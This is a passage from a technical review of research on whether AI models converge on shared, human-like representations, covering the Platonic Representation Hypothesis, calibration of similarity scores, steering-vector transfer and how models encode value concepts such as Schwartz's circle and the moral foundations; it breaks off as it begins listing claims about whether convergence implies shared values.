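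None of this is strong evidence that training on images makes a model's concepts more human-like. To test this, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same additional text, adding images for only one. Wu and colleagues call for experiments of this kind.

Models can nevertheless learn things from images that they do not learn from text. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) used linear probes to test how well different networks represent the attributes of concepts. Image encoders trained with both images and text did better than encoders trained on either alone. Some image-only networks performed comparably to modern language models, but the two kinds of network captured somewhat different attributes.

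### Sound, touch and action

Much less is known about the other senses, because the matched pairs above add only images. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that text carries less of the structure of sound than of sight, since Qwen3 matched the audio network less well than the image network even when prompted to hear. But the audio network may be partly responsible for the weaker match, because it learns low-level patterns such as rhythm and timbre, which people seldom put into words. Versions further trained on sound labels matched Qwen3 much better. Access to audio also doesn't guarantee better judgments about hearing, since GPT-4o's hearing ratings were no closer to people's than GPT-4's.

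The evidence is even thinner for touch and action. A photograph can show a rough surface or a person swinging a hammer, but not how the surface feels or how heavy the hammer is. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low on motor content despite its access to images and video, so it is doubtful that watching actions is enough. A proper test would compare a language model with a copy further trained on data from a robot's own movements and force sensors.

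## Are models trained on different kinds of data converging on one representation?

Training on images barely changes how a language model arranges categories, possibly because text and images lead to much the same arrangement. Huh and colleagues make a more general claim, which they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that networks trained on either images or text are converging on a single statistical model of the world that produced both, and that their representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on a wall, which Huh and colleagues compare to images and text.

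### Three reasons and one test

Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. First, every new task rules out some representations. A network can tell cats from dogs using many different representations, but few of them also work for judging distances or reading signs. Second, if a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks may learn different substitutes while two large ones may both learn the best one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions even when complicated ones would fit the data equally well, and this tendency may strengthen with size.

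The argument from size holds only if different kinds of training have the same best representation. The argument from tasks doesn't apply to specialized systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, because these may do better with shortcuts. A network also can't learn what its data leave out. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a picture.

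There is some evidence of convergence among image networks. Huh and colleagues compared 78 of them and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. To compare image networks with language models, they gave the image networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. They computed the mutual nearest-neighbor score for each pair of networks, using ten neighbors. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with the image networks, and more capable image networks also matched language models better.

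The highest score was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbors in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Longer, more detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the gap seems to come from what short captions omit.

### How unrelated models can look alike

The evidence for convergence depends on comparing small models with large ones, and Gröger and colleagues show that size can raise a similarity score all by itself. Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and each turns n items into vectors of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their linear CKA is

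CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The sum averages zero, but any particular sum misses zero by some amount, and its square averages n. With d² entries, the numerator comes to about nd². In XᵀX, the d entries on the diagonal are each about n, and the remaining entries behave like those of YᵀX, so the sum of squares is about dn² + d²n. YᵀY has the same size. The score is therefore about

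CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d)

For d much smaller than n, this is roughly d/n. With 1,024 items, two unrelated sets of 256-dimensional vectors would score 0.2, and two unrelated sets of 4,096-dimensional vectors would score 0.8. Vectors from real networks are less evenly spread than random ones, which lowers the baseline, but wider models can still score higher even when their representations are no more alike.

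The mutual nearest-neighbor score doesn't have this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbors in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbors in the other. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in the Wikipedia test, however wide the networks are.

Depth causes a different problem, which affects every measure. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models ought to match, so they compare all of them and report the best pair. Two networks with 12 layers offer 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers offer 1,600. Even if every score is pure noise, the highest of 1,600 will tend to beat the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

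μ + Cσ√(log M)

where M is the number of layer pairs, μ and σ are the average and spread of the chance scores, and C is a constant. Large models are usually both wider and deeper than small ones, so both effects push scores in the direction that the hypothesis predicts.

The correction is to measure what each pair of models would score by chance. The researcher shuffles the captions so that pictures have the wrong ones, then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many such shuffles give a range of chance scores. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of them exceed, a raw score s becomes

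calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 thus shrinks to 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models, again with 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the nearest-neighbor score it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The models therefore increasingly match in which items are neighbors, but not in how close those neighbors are. The researchers propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on shared local neighborhoods.

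Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain how neighborhoods could match when distances don't. In their account, a model represents an item as a vector that is a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the item's attributes. The vector for the Golden Gate Bridge might combine the directions for transport and tourist attractions. An item has the same attributes in every model, but each model gives the attributes its own weights. Items that share many attributes will therefore be close together in any good model, while the exact distances depend on the weights. The account also implies that models should agree less about items they have rarely encountered, since their vectors for these are noisier. Consistent with this, Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words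 than on rare ones.

### Fifteen million pictures

Ten neighbors are about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, the pictures nearest to a car may be other vehicles because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the test with far more pictures. With millions available, an image network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model can find a caption about the same car model, so both can make sensible choices but pick different pictures.

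With 1,024 pictures, the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.135 when compared on each picture's ten nearest neighbors and 0.058 on its single nearest neighbor. With 15 million pictures, the scores fell to 0.008 and 0.001. A score of 0.008 means that the two models shared any of the ten neighbors for at most 8 percent of the pictures. That is still far above chance, but most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues show from the larger collections are near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same photograph shifted by a few pixels.

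Scores fell much less for two models trained on the same kind of data. Pairs of language models and pairs of image networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test doesn't cause the same drop for every pair of models. The score for text and images also stayed stable when the researchers kept the number of neighbors at 1 percent of the collection as it grew. But 1 percent of 15 million is 150,000 pictures, too many to count as close neighbors.

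This changes the meaning of the result that survived calibration. The neighborhoods in that study are local because the formula ignores distant items. But with ten neighbors out of about a thousand varied pictures, the score mostly reflects whether the models group vehicles with vehicles and birds with birds. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived and the "global" agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap. If they are right, the calibrated result gives no reason to think models agree on fine detail.

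The predicted improvement with ability has also stalled. Koepke and colleagues fitted the trend to the original language models and used it to predict the alignment scores of newer, stronger ones. When they measured ability with tests of science, general knowledge, math and logic, the trend predicted the new scores less well than guessing their average. The trend partly continued for two measures closer to plain next-word prediction. The image side, which they held fixed, might be limiting the scores, although they saw the same plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2.

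They then tested whether better captions would close the gap. Using ImageNet photographs and machine-written captions of up to 500 words, they measured how closely text and image models agreed, taking the agreement between two good image networks as the ceiling. Text and image models reached 83 to 92 percent of the ceiling by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by RSA, which takes the whole ordering of distances into account. The scores stopped improving once captions had 100 to 250 words.

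The two measures differ so much because CKA gives the most weight to the largest directions of variation. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions in each model, RSA between text and images reached 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind share the smaller directions, so these aren't noise.

Among photographs from the same ImageNet class, RSA reached 77 to 85 percent of the ceiling, well above the figure for all photographs. This doesn't fit a simple picture of shared coarse structure and different fine structure. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so almost every pair in the full comparison shows two different kinds of thing. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about matters such as whether a photograph of a spaniel is closer to one of a teapot or one of a truck, which may not matter much.

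### What each study tested

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the different standards they apply. It calls one standard stronger than another if any two models that meet the first must also meet the second. For example, two models with identical distances must also have identical neighbors, but models can share all their neighbors and still have quite different distances. Some standards can't be ranked against each other, so together they form a lattice rather than a single ranking. The table lists the main results from the strongest standard to the weakest. The last two rows apply the same standard at different scales.

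| What two models must share | Where it comes up | Result for text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Every distance | Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument | derived only for an idealized world |
| Distances, up to overall scale (CKA) | Gröger and colleagues | growth with ability largely disappears after correction |
| The order of all distances (RSA) | Koepke and colleagues | 51–58% of the vision ceiling |
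| The nearest 10 of 15 million | Koepke and colleagues | 0.008 |
| The nearest 10 of 1,024 | Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues | at most 0.16, but growth with ability survives correction |

The hypothesis belongs in the top row, while its original evidence belongs in the bottom one.

Shi and colleagues also question the second row. They show that when a researcher shuffles the items, CKA averages

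√(Pₓ · Pᵧ) / (n − 1)

where P is a representation's effective number of dimensions, which is small if a few directions hold most of the variation. P differs from layer to layer. If a researcher picks the best-matching layers and then applies the correction, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance baseline, even if the best match was elsewhere. In the LLaMA-1 family, this turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When the researchers instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the size trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested. Whether overall geometry converges is therefore an open question again.

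None of these trends is very robust. The LLaMA-1 result is based on three model sizes. In the BLOOMZ family, skipping the routine clipping of extreme values reversed the trend at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbor score.

Shi and colleagues point out that some of the drop with 15 million pictures comes from the change of scale, because enlarging a collection while keeping ten neighbors makes the test finer. This is true, but it doesn't show that the models agree on fine detail. In their own experiments, doubling the collection lowered the score by about a third for text–image pairs, about 14 percent for pairs of image networks, and less than 1 percent for pairs of the same language model trained from different random starting points.

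Text and image models also put the distances in different orders, rather than just stretching them differently. Allowing for any stretching that preserves order, beyond a simple linear adjustment, explained only about 0.1 percent more of the mismatch.

### Moving a word from one model into another

All of these studies compare recorded vectors, which doesn't show whether the shared structure affects what a model does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead compares how internal states affect output.

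Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives each word a direction inside a model. Choose a layer, nudge one of the numbers in the model's internal state there, and record how much each number in the final state changes. The table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many passages of text gives a matrix J, which summarizes how small pushes at that layer usually carry through to the end. To choose its output, the model scores each word by comparing the final state with a stored vector u for that word. The direction

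v = Jᵀu

is then the push that most raises the word's score. Pushing a model along its "dog" direction makes it more likely to write "dog" and also, to a lesser degree, "puppy".

Murphy and Brostow first compared how 23 language models arrange these directions for 1,456 words. They used a version of CKA with a chance baseline of zero, so the objection about width doesn't apply. Agreement between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. Agreement between the stored output vectors alone was 0.64, so the layers in between add to the agreement.

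Next they tried one model's directions inside another. They took words that both models know, found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of directions, and tested it on words they had left out. A rotation can't change the shape of an arrangement, so this works only if the two arrangements already have a similar shape. When they transferred a direction between language models, its side effects on other words correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction.

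One experiment transferred directions from the text-only Llama 3.1 into Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The researchers subtracted Llama's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result, and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then identified the animal as an elephant. In another test, they used images with the same kind of object on each side and changed the representation of only one half. Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, 92 percent of tests led Qwen3-VL to identify the new object in that half and not the other. The success rate was 100 percent with Qwen3-VL's own directions and zero with directions transferred using a rotation fitted to mismatched words. In SDXL, which generates pictures from text, transferred directions replaced the object in 55 percent of pictures, compared with 89 percent for SDXL's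 own directions.

This is stronger evidence than a match between distances, because a direction taken from one model changes what another model does. However, developers trained both Qwen3-VL and SDXL on pictures paired with text, so they already connect images to words. Simple word statistics also account for a good part of the effect. On whole photographs, directions from the language models worked 87 percent of the time, while rotated GloVe vectors, built from counts of words that occur together, worked 51 percent of the time.

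To avoid the paired text, Murphy and Brostow used 19 classifiers trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes without processing any sentences. A language model's direction for a class left out of the fitting raised the classifiers' odds of that class about 20-fold. Directions also transferred from the classifiers to the language models, and all 437 pairs of models showed an effect both ways. But on a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 20 to 23 percent as large as that of the receiving model's own direction. When language models steered the classifiers, closely related classes shared about two-thirds of the increase, so the steering was mostly toward the right general category.

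These classifiers learned from human-chosen labels, although they were not trained on text. ImageNet takes its classes from the English words in WordNet, and people checked which photographs belong in each class. A network trained on these labels to tell spaniels from terriers learns some of the distinctions English speakers make with words.

Networks that learned from images without labels did not align in this way. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, with simple classifiers attached, matched the language models less well than networks with randomized layers, and larger versions did worse than smaller ones. The method may partly explain this, because these networks have no word or class outputs of their own for the Jacobian to trace. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that a network can learn these directions from images alone.

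Fitting a rotation also requires a list of matching words, but vec2vec, a method Jha and colleagues published in 2025, needs no matching examples. It learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's by requiring that a vector translated there and back end up where it started. Researchers often cite such results as evidence of convergence. Koepke and colleagues object that these results come from restricted settings, such as image collections with only 100 categories, and do not scale to realistic collections of pictures and text.

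### Similar representations, different reasoning

Models could also represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in math, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity between models, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models converge in how they take in a problem but not in how they work out an answer.

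The size of this gap is uncertain because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The result also seems to conflict with Murphy and Brostow's finding that agreement rises toward the last layers, but both can be true, because models may have similar directions for words and still combine them differently when solving a particular problem.

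Usama and Chang found that, overall, models' representations were more similar on problems that most models failed (CKA 0.897) than on those that most models solved (0.830), the opposite of what we would expect if models were converging on reality. Nearest neighbors showed the same pattern. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for math, where models agreed more on the easy problems (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76). They suggest that math allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly. This would be a small-scale version of the argument from tasks, but they offer it only as an after-the-fact explanation.

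Untrained networks with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. A nearest-neighbor comparison showed the same pattern. The networks are all transformers and received the same problems, which is apparently enough to produce a high score without any training. A raw CKA score of 0.8 between two trained language models is therefore no evidence that they have learned the same things about the world.

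### Common sources

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, used 1,000 prompts, each with two computer-generated pictures and a record of which one a person preferred. They fitted linear maps between the vectors of language models and those of DINOv2. Neither kind of model had learned from pictures and text together. For every pair of models, the maps were more accurate for the preferred pictures. They take this result as a sign that the shared structure captures fine distinctions that matter to people.

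A simpler explanation is that people reject pictures that are malformed or leave out part of the prompt, and such pictures would also be harder to predict from the text. Preferring one picture to another is also different from judging which things are alike, so the result doesn't show that the models' geometry resembles people's. In a matching test with several captions per photograph, He and colleagues used CLIP scores in place of human preferences, so that test compares models with another model.

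Brain scans provide a more direct comparison with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies and concludes that larger and more capable language models tend to predict brain activity better, as the hypothesis would suggest. But one of the studies found that the benefit of size shrinks or even reverses after controlling for the length of the models' vectors. Longer vectors can therefore inflate a model's agreement with people as well as its agreement with other models.

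Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for agreement with people because the models share so many sources. People wrote the captions and web pages, decided what to photograph, and chose ImageNet's classes. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and that everyone designs for the same kinds of hardware. Two models with the same sources can end up alike even if neither has independently learned the structure of the world.

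Common sources don't guarantee a human-like representation, either. Among the vision networks Mahner and colleagues compared, even the more widely shared dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices only modestly better than guessing. If models did converge on an accurate picture of reality, they would also differ from people wherever people are wrong, as most people are about the direction from San Diego to Reno.

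Models can also resemble one another because their training data have the same gaps. All four language models that Xu and colleagues tested on word ratings were weak on bodily actions, perhaps because people seldom write down how a movement feels. Such models could agree closely with one another about those words and still all differ from people in the same way.

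## Are value concepts arranged in models as they are in people?

People use value concepts, such as fairness, harm and loyalty, to judge what is good or right. These concepts are harder to study than colors or tools because researchers can't show fairness to a person and a model the way they can show a color or a tool. Researchers therefore usually compare models with a psychological theory of how values relate to one another, and two theories dominate this work.

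### Schwartz's circle and the moral foundations

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of ten basic values, along with tests of it in 20 countries. The values form a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Values next to each other on the circle have compatible goals, and those on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who cares a lot about achievement is likely to care about power too, but less likely to care about universalism. The circle divides into four broad groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. A later version has 19 values, and computer scientists often add a twentieth, objectivity.

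Schwartz's circle is a different kind of geometry from the color wheel, which comes from judgments of how alike two colors are. The circle comes from how important people say each value is to them. Two values are close if people who rate one as important tend to rate the other as important too.

*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting values in text, describes the circle as having broad cross-cultural support. That support is for the order of the values, not their importance, so people in two countries can share the circle and still differ on whether tradition matters more than pleasure. The circle is also a pattern across many people and may not describe any particular person.

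Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, traces moral judgment to at least five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty or split fairness in two. The classic version groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold communities together. This grouping is less consistent across cultures than Schwartz's circle. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes questionnaire research in which the links among the foundations varied substantially between societies, and no single grouping fit every society. A model that doesn't reproduce the two groups may therefore still resemble some people.

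### Do steering directions form a circle?

Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether the vectors that steer a model toward different values form Schwartz's circle. They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral, and used 200 per value. Most of the value-expressing answers came from real arguments that people had labeled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral ones. In the simplest method, the vector for a value is

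v = (average internal state for answers expressing the value) − (average for neutral answers)

The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, then measured the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs. For the human arrangement, they placed the values 18 degrees apart around a circle and took the cosine of the angle between each pair. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the two sets of similarities for Qwen3.5-9B.

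| Source of the vectors | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states, with no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average difference, as above | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Average difference, computed over sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods that optimize the model's answers directly | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The circle is present but faint. It was clearer in larger models, with the average-difference method's result rising from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. But the paper reports two different results for this method on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The very small p-values (below 10⁻¹³ for the best result) also overstate the certainty, because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, when all of them come from the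 same 20 vectors.

The labels may explain part of the match. An argument can express several values, and people probably often gave the same argument two neighboring labels, such as benevolence and universalism. The vectors for those values would then be similar because they come from some of the same arguments, regardless of how the model organizes values. When Abootorabi and colleagues favored arguments with a single label, the four methods based on differences scored between 0.26 and 0.44 across Qwen and Llama. They point out that the score for unsteered states fell too, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop. Only about half of the arguments in this check had a single label, so it only partly removes the problem.

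The last row of the table shows that steering can work without any of this circular structure. The optimized vectors raised the rate at which Qwen chose the value-expressing answer by 6 to 10 percentage points, not far below the 9 to 12 points for the other methods. However, their side effects were less orderly, while the vectors that formed more of a circle also tended to make the model favor neighboring values and disfavor opposing ones. This is good evidence that the circular structure affects the model's answers.

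*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used the ten-value version and vectors from models' answers to real user questions. After rotation, a flat map of Qwen2.5-7B's vectors matched the positions of Schwartz's four broad groups with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. If each group counts as one point, this is a weak result, because four random points match the corners of a square with an average R² of 0.5 after rotation and rescaling. The match for the ten separate values is more informative, and it was significantly better than chance.

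### Do models group the moral foundations as the theory does?

Yu and colleagues studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and another 200 about breaches of ordinary social norms, to compute a direction for each foundation. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

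All five directions separated the relevant posts from the social-norm posts in every base model, so the distinctions exist before alignment training. The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, but even there a relevant post scored above a social-norm post only about 61 percent of the time in the typical base model.

The foundations did not form the theory's two groups. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the distance from authority was 0.07 for loyalty and 0.82 for sanctity. The models' moral geometry, which Yu and colleagues describe as aligned with human judgments, is aligned only in that it tells the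 foundations apart. They did not measure how the foundations relate to one another in people, so those relations can be compared here only with the theory.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) also failed to find the two groups in a smaller study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, which fitted linear probes for six foundations in three OLMo models. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10 even if the theory's split had fitted best. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that sanctity was isolated. Abootorabi and colleagues, however, found slightly more similarity within the theory's groups than between them, by 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine for the difference-based methods. The findings on how models arrange the foundations are therefore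 inconsistent.

One reason for the disagreement may be that a direction picks up the topics of the examples as well as the value. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write texts for and against the value of security. Words like "digital" and "financial" were common only in the positive texts, so a direction fitted to these texts would partly detect banking and computers. Sanctity might be separate from other values in some models simply because its scenarios involve unusual subjects.

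### Recognizing a value in a concrete case

A person who understands curiosity can recognize it in a story that never mentions it, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a hidden diary they found. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether value concepts in six open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, extend to concrete cases in this way. They covered ten values, including equality, patriotism, courage and rest. For each value, they trained a linear probe on short discussions of abstract statements, in which GPT-4o had scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value.

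The researchers then applied the probes to descriptions of events and to the reasoning behind decisions. In all six models, each probe responded more strongly to texts about its own value than to texts about the others. The probes' scores for events also agreed closely with ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models therefore seem to represent something that a definition of curiosity and a story about it have in common.

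It is less clear that this common element is the human concept. GPT-4o supplied the training scores and wrote many of the stories, and the outside ratings also came from language models. If these models all represent "discipline" differently from people in the same way, the test would not have revealed it. The test also shows only whether the model distinguishes ten values, not whether it arranges them as people do.

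Adding the direction of a value's probe to a model's internal state changed which events the model judged relevant to that value and which of two actions it chose, but not its judgments of abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the models were already almost certain about the abstract descriptions, so there was little room for change. The researchers had removed such clear-cut cases from the events and decisions.

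### When different kinds of good run together

People don't usually confuse moral goodness with good grammar. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set of 68 sentences, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four prices, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Models rated the sentences for morality, grammar or economic value. People rated the first set for morality and grammar, with about 41 ratings per sentence, and their morality ratings were almost unrelated to their grammar ratings (r = 0.05).

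| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Economic ratings with actual prices | Economic ratings with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

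On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Morality affected the grammar ratings of most open models, but not those of closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano. The number of parameters made no difference, but models from the same family tended to behave alike. The models' moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher and were almost unaffected by grammar or price.

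The economic results are harder to interpret because the researchers compared them with retail prices instead of asking people for economic ratings. The prompt also asked for the value of the whole sentence, so some models may have rated the deed instead of the watch. The grammar results don't have this problem and are stronger evidence that the models differ from people.

The same merger appears inside the models. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. Cho and colleagues then reversed each internal state along the moral direction while the model rated grammar or economic value. Both kinds of rating became more accurate, and the peak correlation between economic ratings and prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral content had therefore been interfering with these ratings. Removing the moral component instead of reversing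 it had not worked reliably in their preliminary checks, and they are unsure why.

A coarse similarity test could easily miss such a merger. If three virtues (kindness, fairness and loyalty) replace the fruits in the earlier example, and three wrongs (cruelty, cheating and betrayal) replace the tools, a model with only a good-to-bad scale would put all the virtues at one point and all the wrongs at another. It would still score 0.99, even though it could not distinguish kindness from loyalty. GPT-4's close agreement with people on the pleasantness of words suggests that models learn such a scale easily.

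The test would also miss the confusion with grammar because none of the six items is good in one way and bad in another. Cho and colleagues' sentences reveal the confusion because they vary one kind of goodness independently of the other. This objection applies less to Schwartz's circle. People consider all its values worth pursuing, and Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted what the 20 vectors had in common, so a general sense of "good" can't produce the circle.

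### Ranking values against one another

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. This is a different group from the one that collected the odd-one-out choices. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements by priority into nine columns, each with a fixed number of places. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the same statements ten times at each of two randomness settings.

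The people's rankings fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers call "Empathic Protection" (22 people), "Civic Decency" (8) and "Liberty & Accountability" (5). The researchers used these viewpoints to place each statement on a human map, then compared the distances between statements with those on each model's map. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.18.

These figures are weaker evidence against a shared structure than they look, because the two kinds of map aren't equivalent. The human map comes from differences between viewpoints, while each model's map comes from differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, which may be mostly noise. Two Qwen3 models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no map.

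Comparing the rankings directly avoids this problem. The correlation between a model's average ranking and the closest human viewpoint had a median of only 0.14 and never exceeded 0.33. This may be partly because the task is unreliable for models. GPT-5.1's rankings under different wordings of the prompt correlated at just 0.10 and 0.30. Priorities are also different from concepts, because two people can agree on what tradition is and still rank it very differently.

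### Alignment training and culture

After training a model on text, developers usually tune it to follow instructions and train it on human preferences, partly to instill certain values. In Qwen3.5-9B, this later training weakened the circle considerably, as the table of steering vectors shows. Abootorabi and colleagues made this comparison in only one model, and the effect may depend on the developer. Yu and colleagues found that later training made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B, but it made care much easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier in Mistral 7B. Cho and colleagues found the confusion between kinds of good both before and after this training in the three models they checked. Later training thus seems to adjust a structure that models learn from text, but it does not always bring that structure closer to the human pattern.

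There is less direct evidence on culture. Yu and colleagues cite research indicating that mostly English training text skews models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that the bias may persist in multilingual models. Han and colleagues found that value vectors from English conversations also work in other languages. The vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.9 points in English and by 1.3 to 2.1 points in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

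This shows that the model uses similar directions in all five languages, but it doesn't show that those directions fit the people who speak each language. If the links among moral foundations differ between societies, a model with one arrangement for every language will match some societies better than others. GPT-4 placed the boundary between dark and light blue differently in Russian and English. A comparable test for values would measure how the model relates them in each language and compare the results with how speakers of that language relate them.

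### How the evidence compares with color

The evidence for values is weaker than the evidence for color, partly because values have no physical stimulus. A researcher can measure the light from a color patch and show the same patch to everyone. Studies of values often compare the model with an arrangement predicted by theory, such as an evenly spaced circle, so a mismatch could mean that the model differs from people or that the theory does. None of the studies above asked people how similar two values are and compared their answers with a model's for the same pairs, as researchers have done for colors. However, values may be easier than colors to learn from text alone, because people learn much of what they know about a value such as fairness from what others say about it, rather than by seeing it.

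Disagreement among people also lowers the noise ceiling, so a correlation of 0.5 with Schwartz's circle might be closer to the best possible score than it looks, though nobody has calculated that ceiling. Disagreement also makes it less clear whom a model should match, because a model could fit the average of the three viewpoints without fitting any of them. The amount of disagreement depends on the question. People in the entanglement study agreed closely about which deeds were wrong (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.82), since many were extreme.

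People often argue in writing about what is fair, cruel or disloyal, but they seldom write that teal is closer to green than to purple. A text-only model therefore has a better chance of learning how people relate values than how they relate colors. A match between the model's arrangement of values and people's is also less surprising, because psychologists have published Schwartz's circle, the moral foundations and the questionnaires behind them, and a model may have been trained on the theory it is tested against. Even if it wasn't, people's descriptions of their own values could explain the match.

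## Does convergence give reason to expect AI to share human values?

Models learn a good deal about human values from text, even if they arrange them only roughly as people do. Some alignment researchers hope that this will take AI systems most of the way to sharing those values. Their argument rests on five claims:

1. There are only so many good ways to summarize the world, so capable learners tend to form the same concepts.
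2. Human values, or the things people value, are among those concepts.
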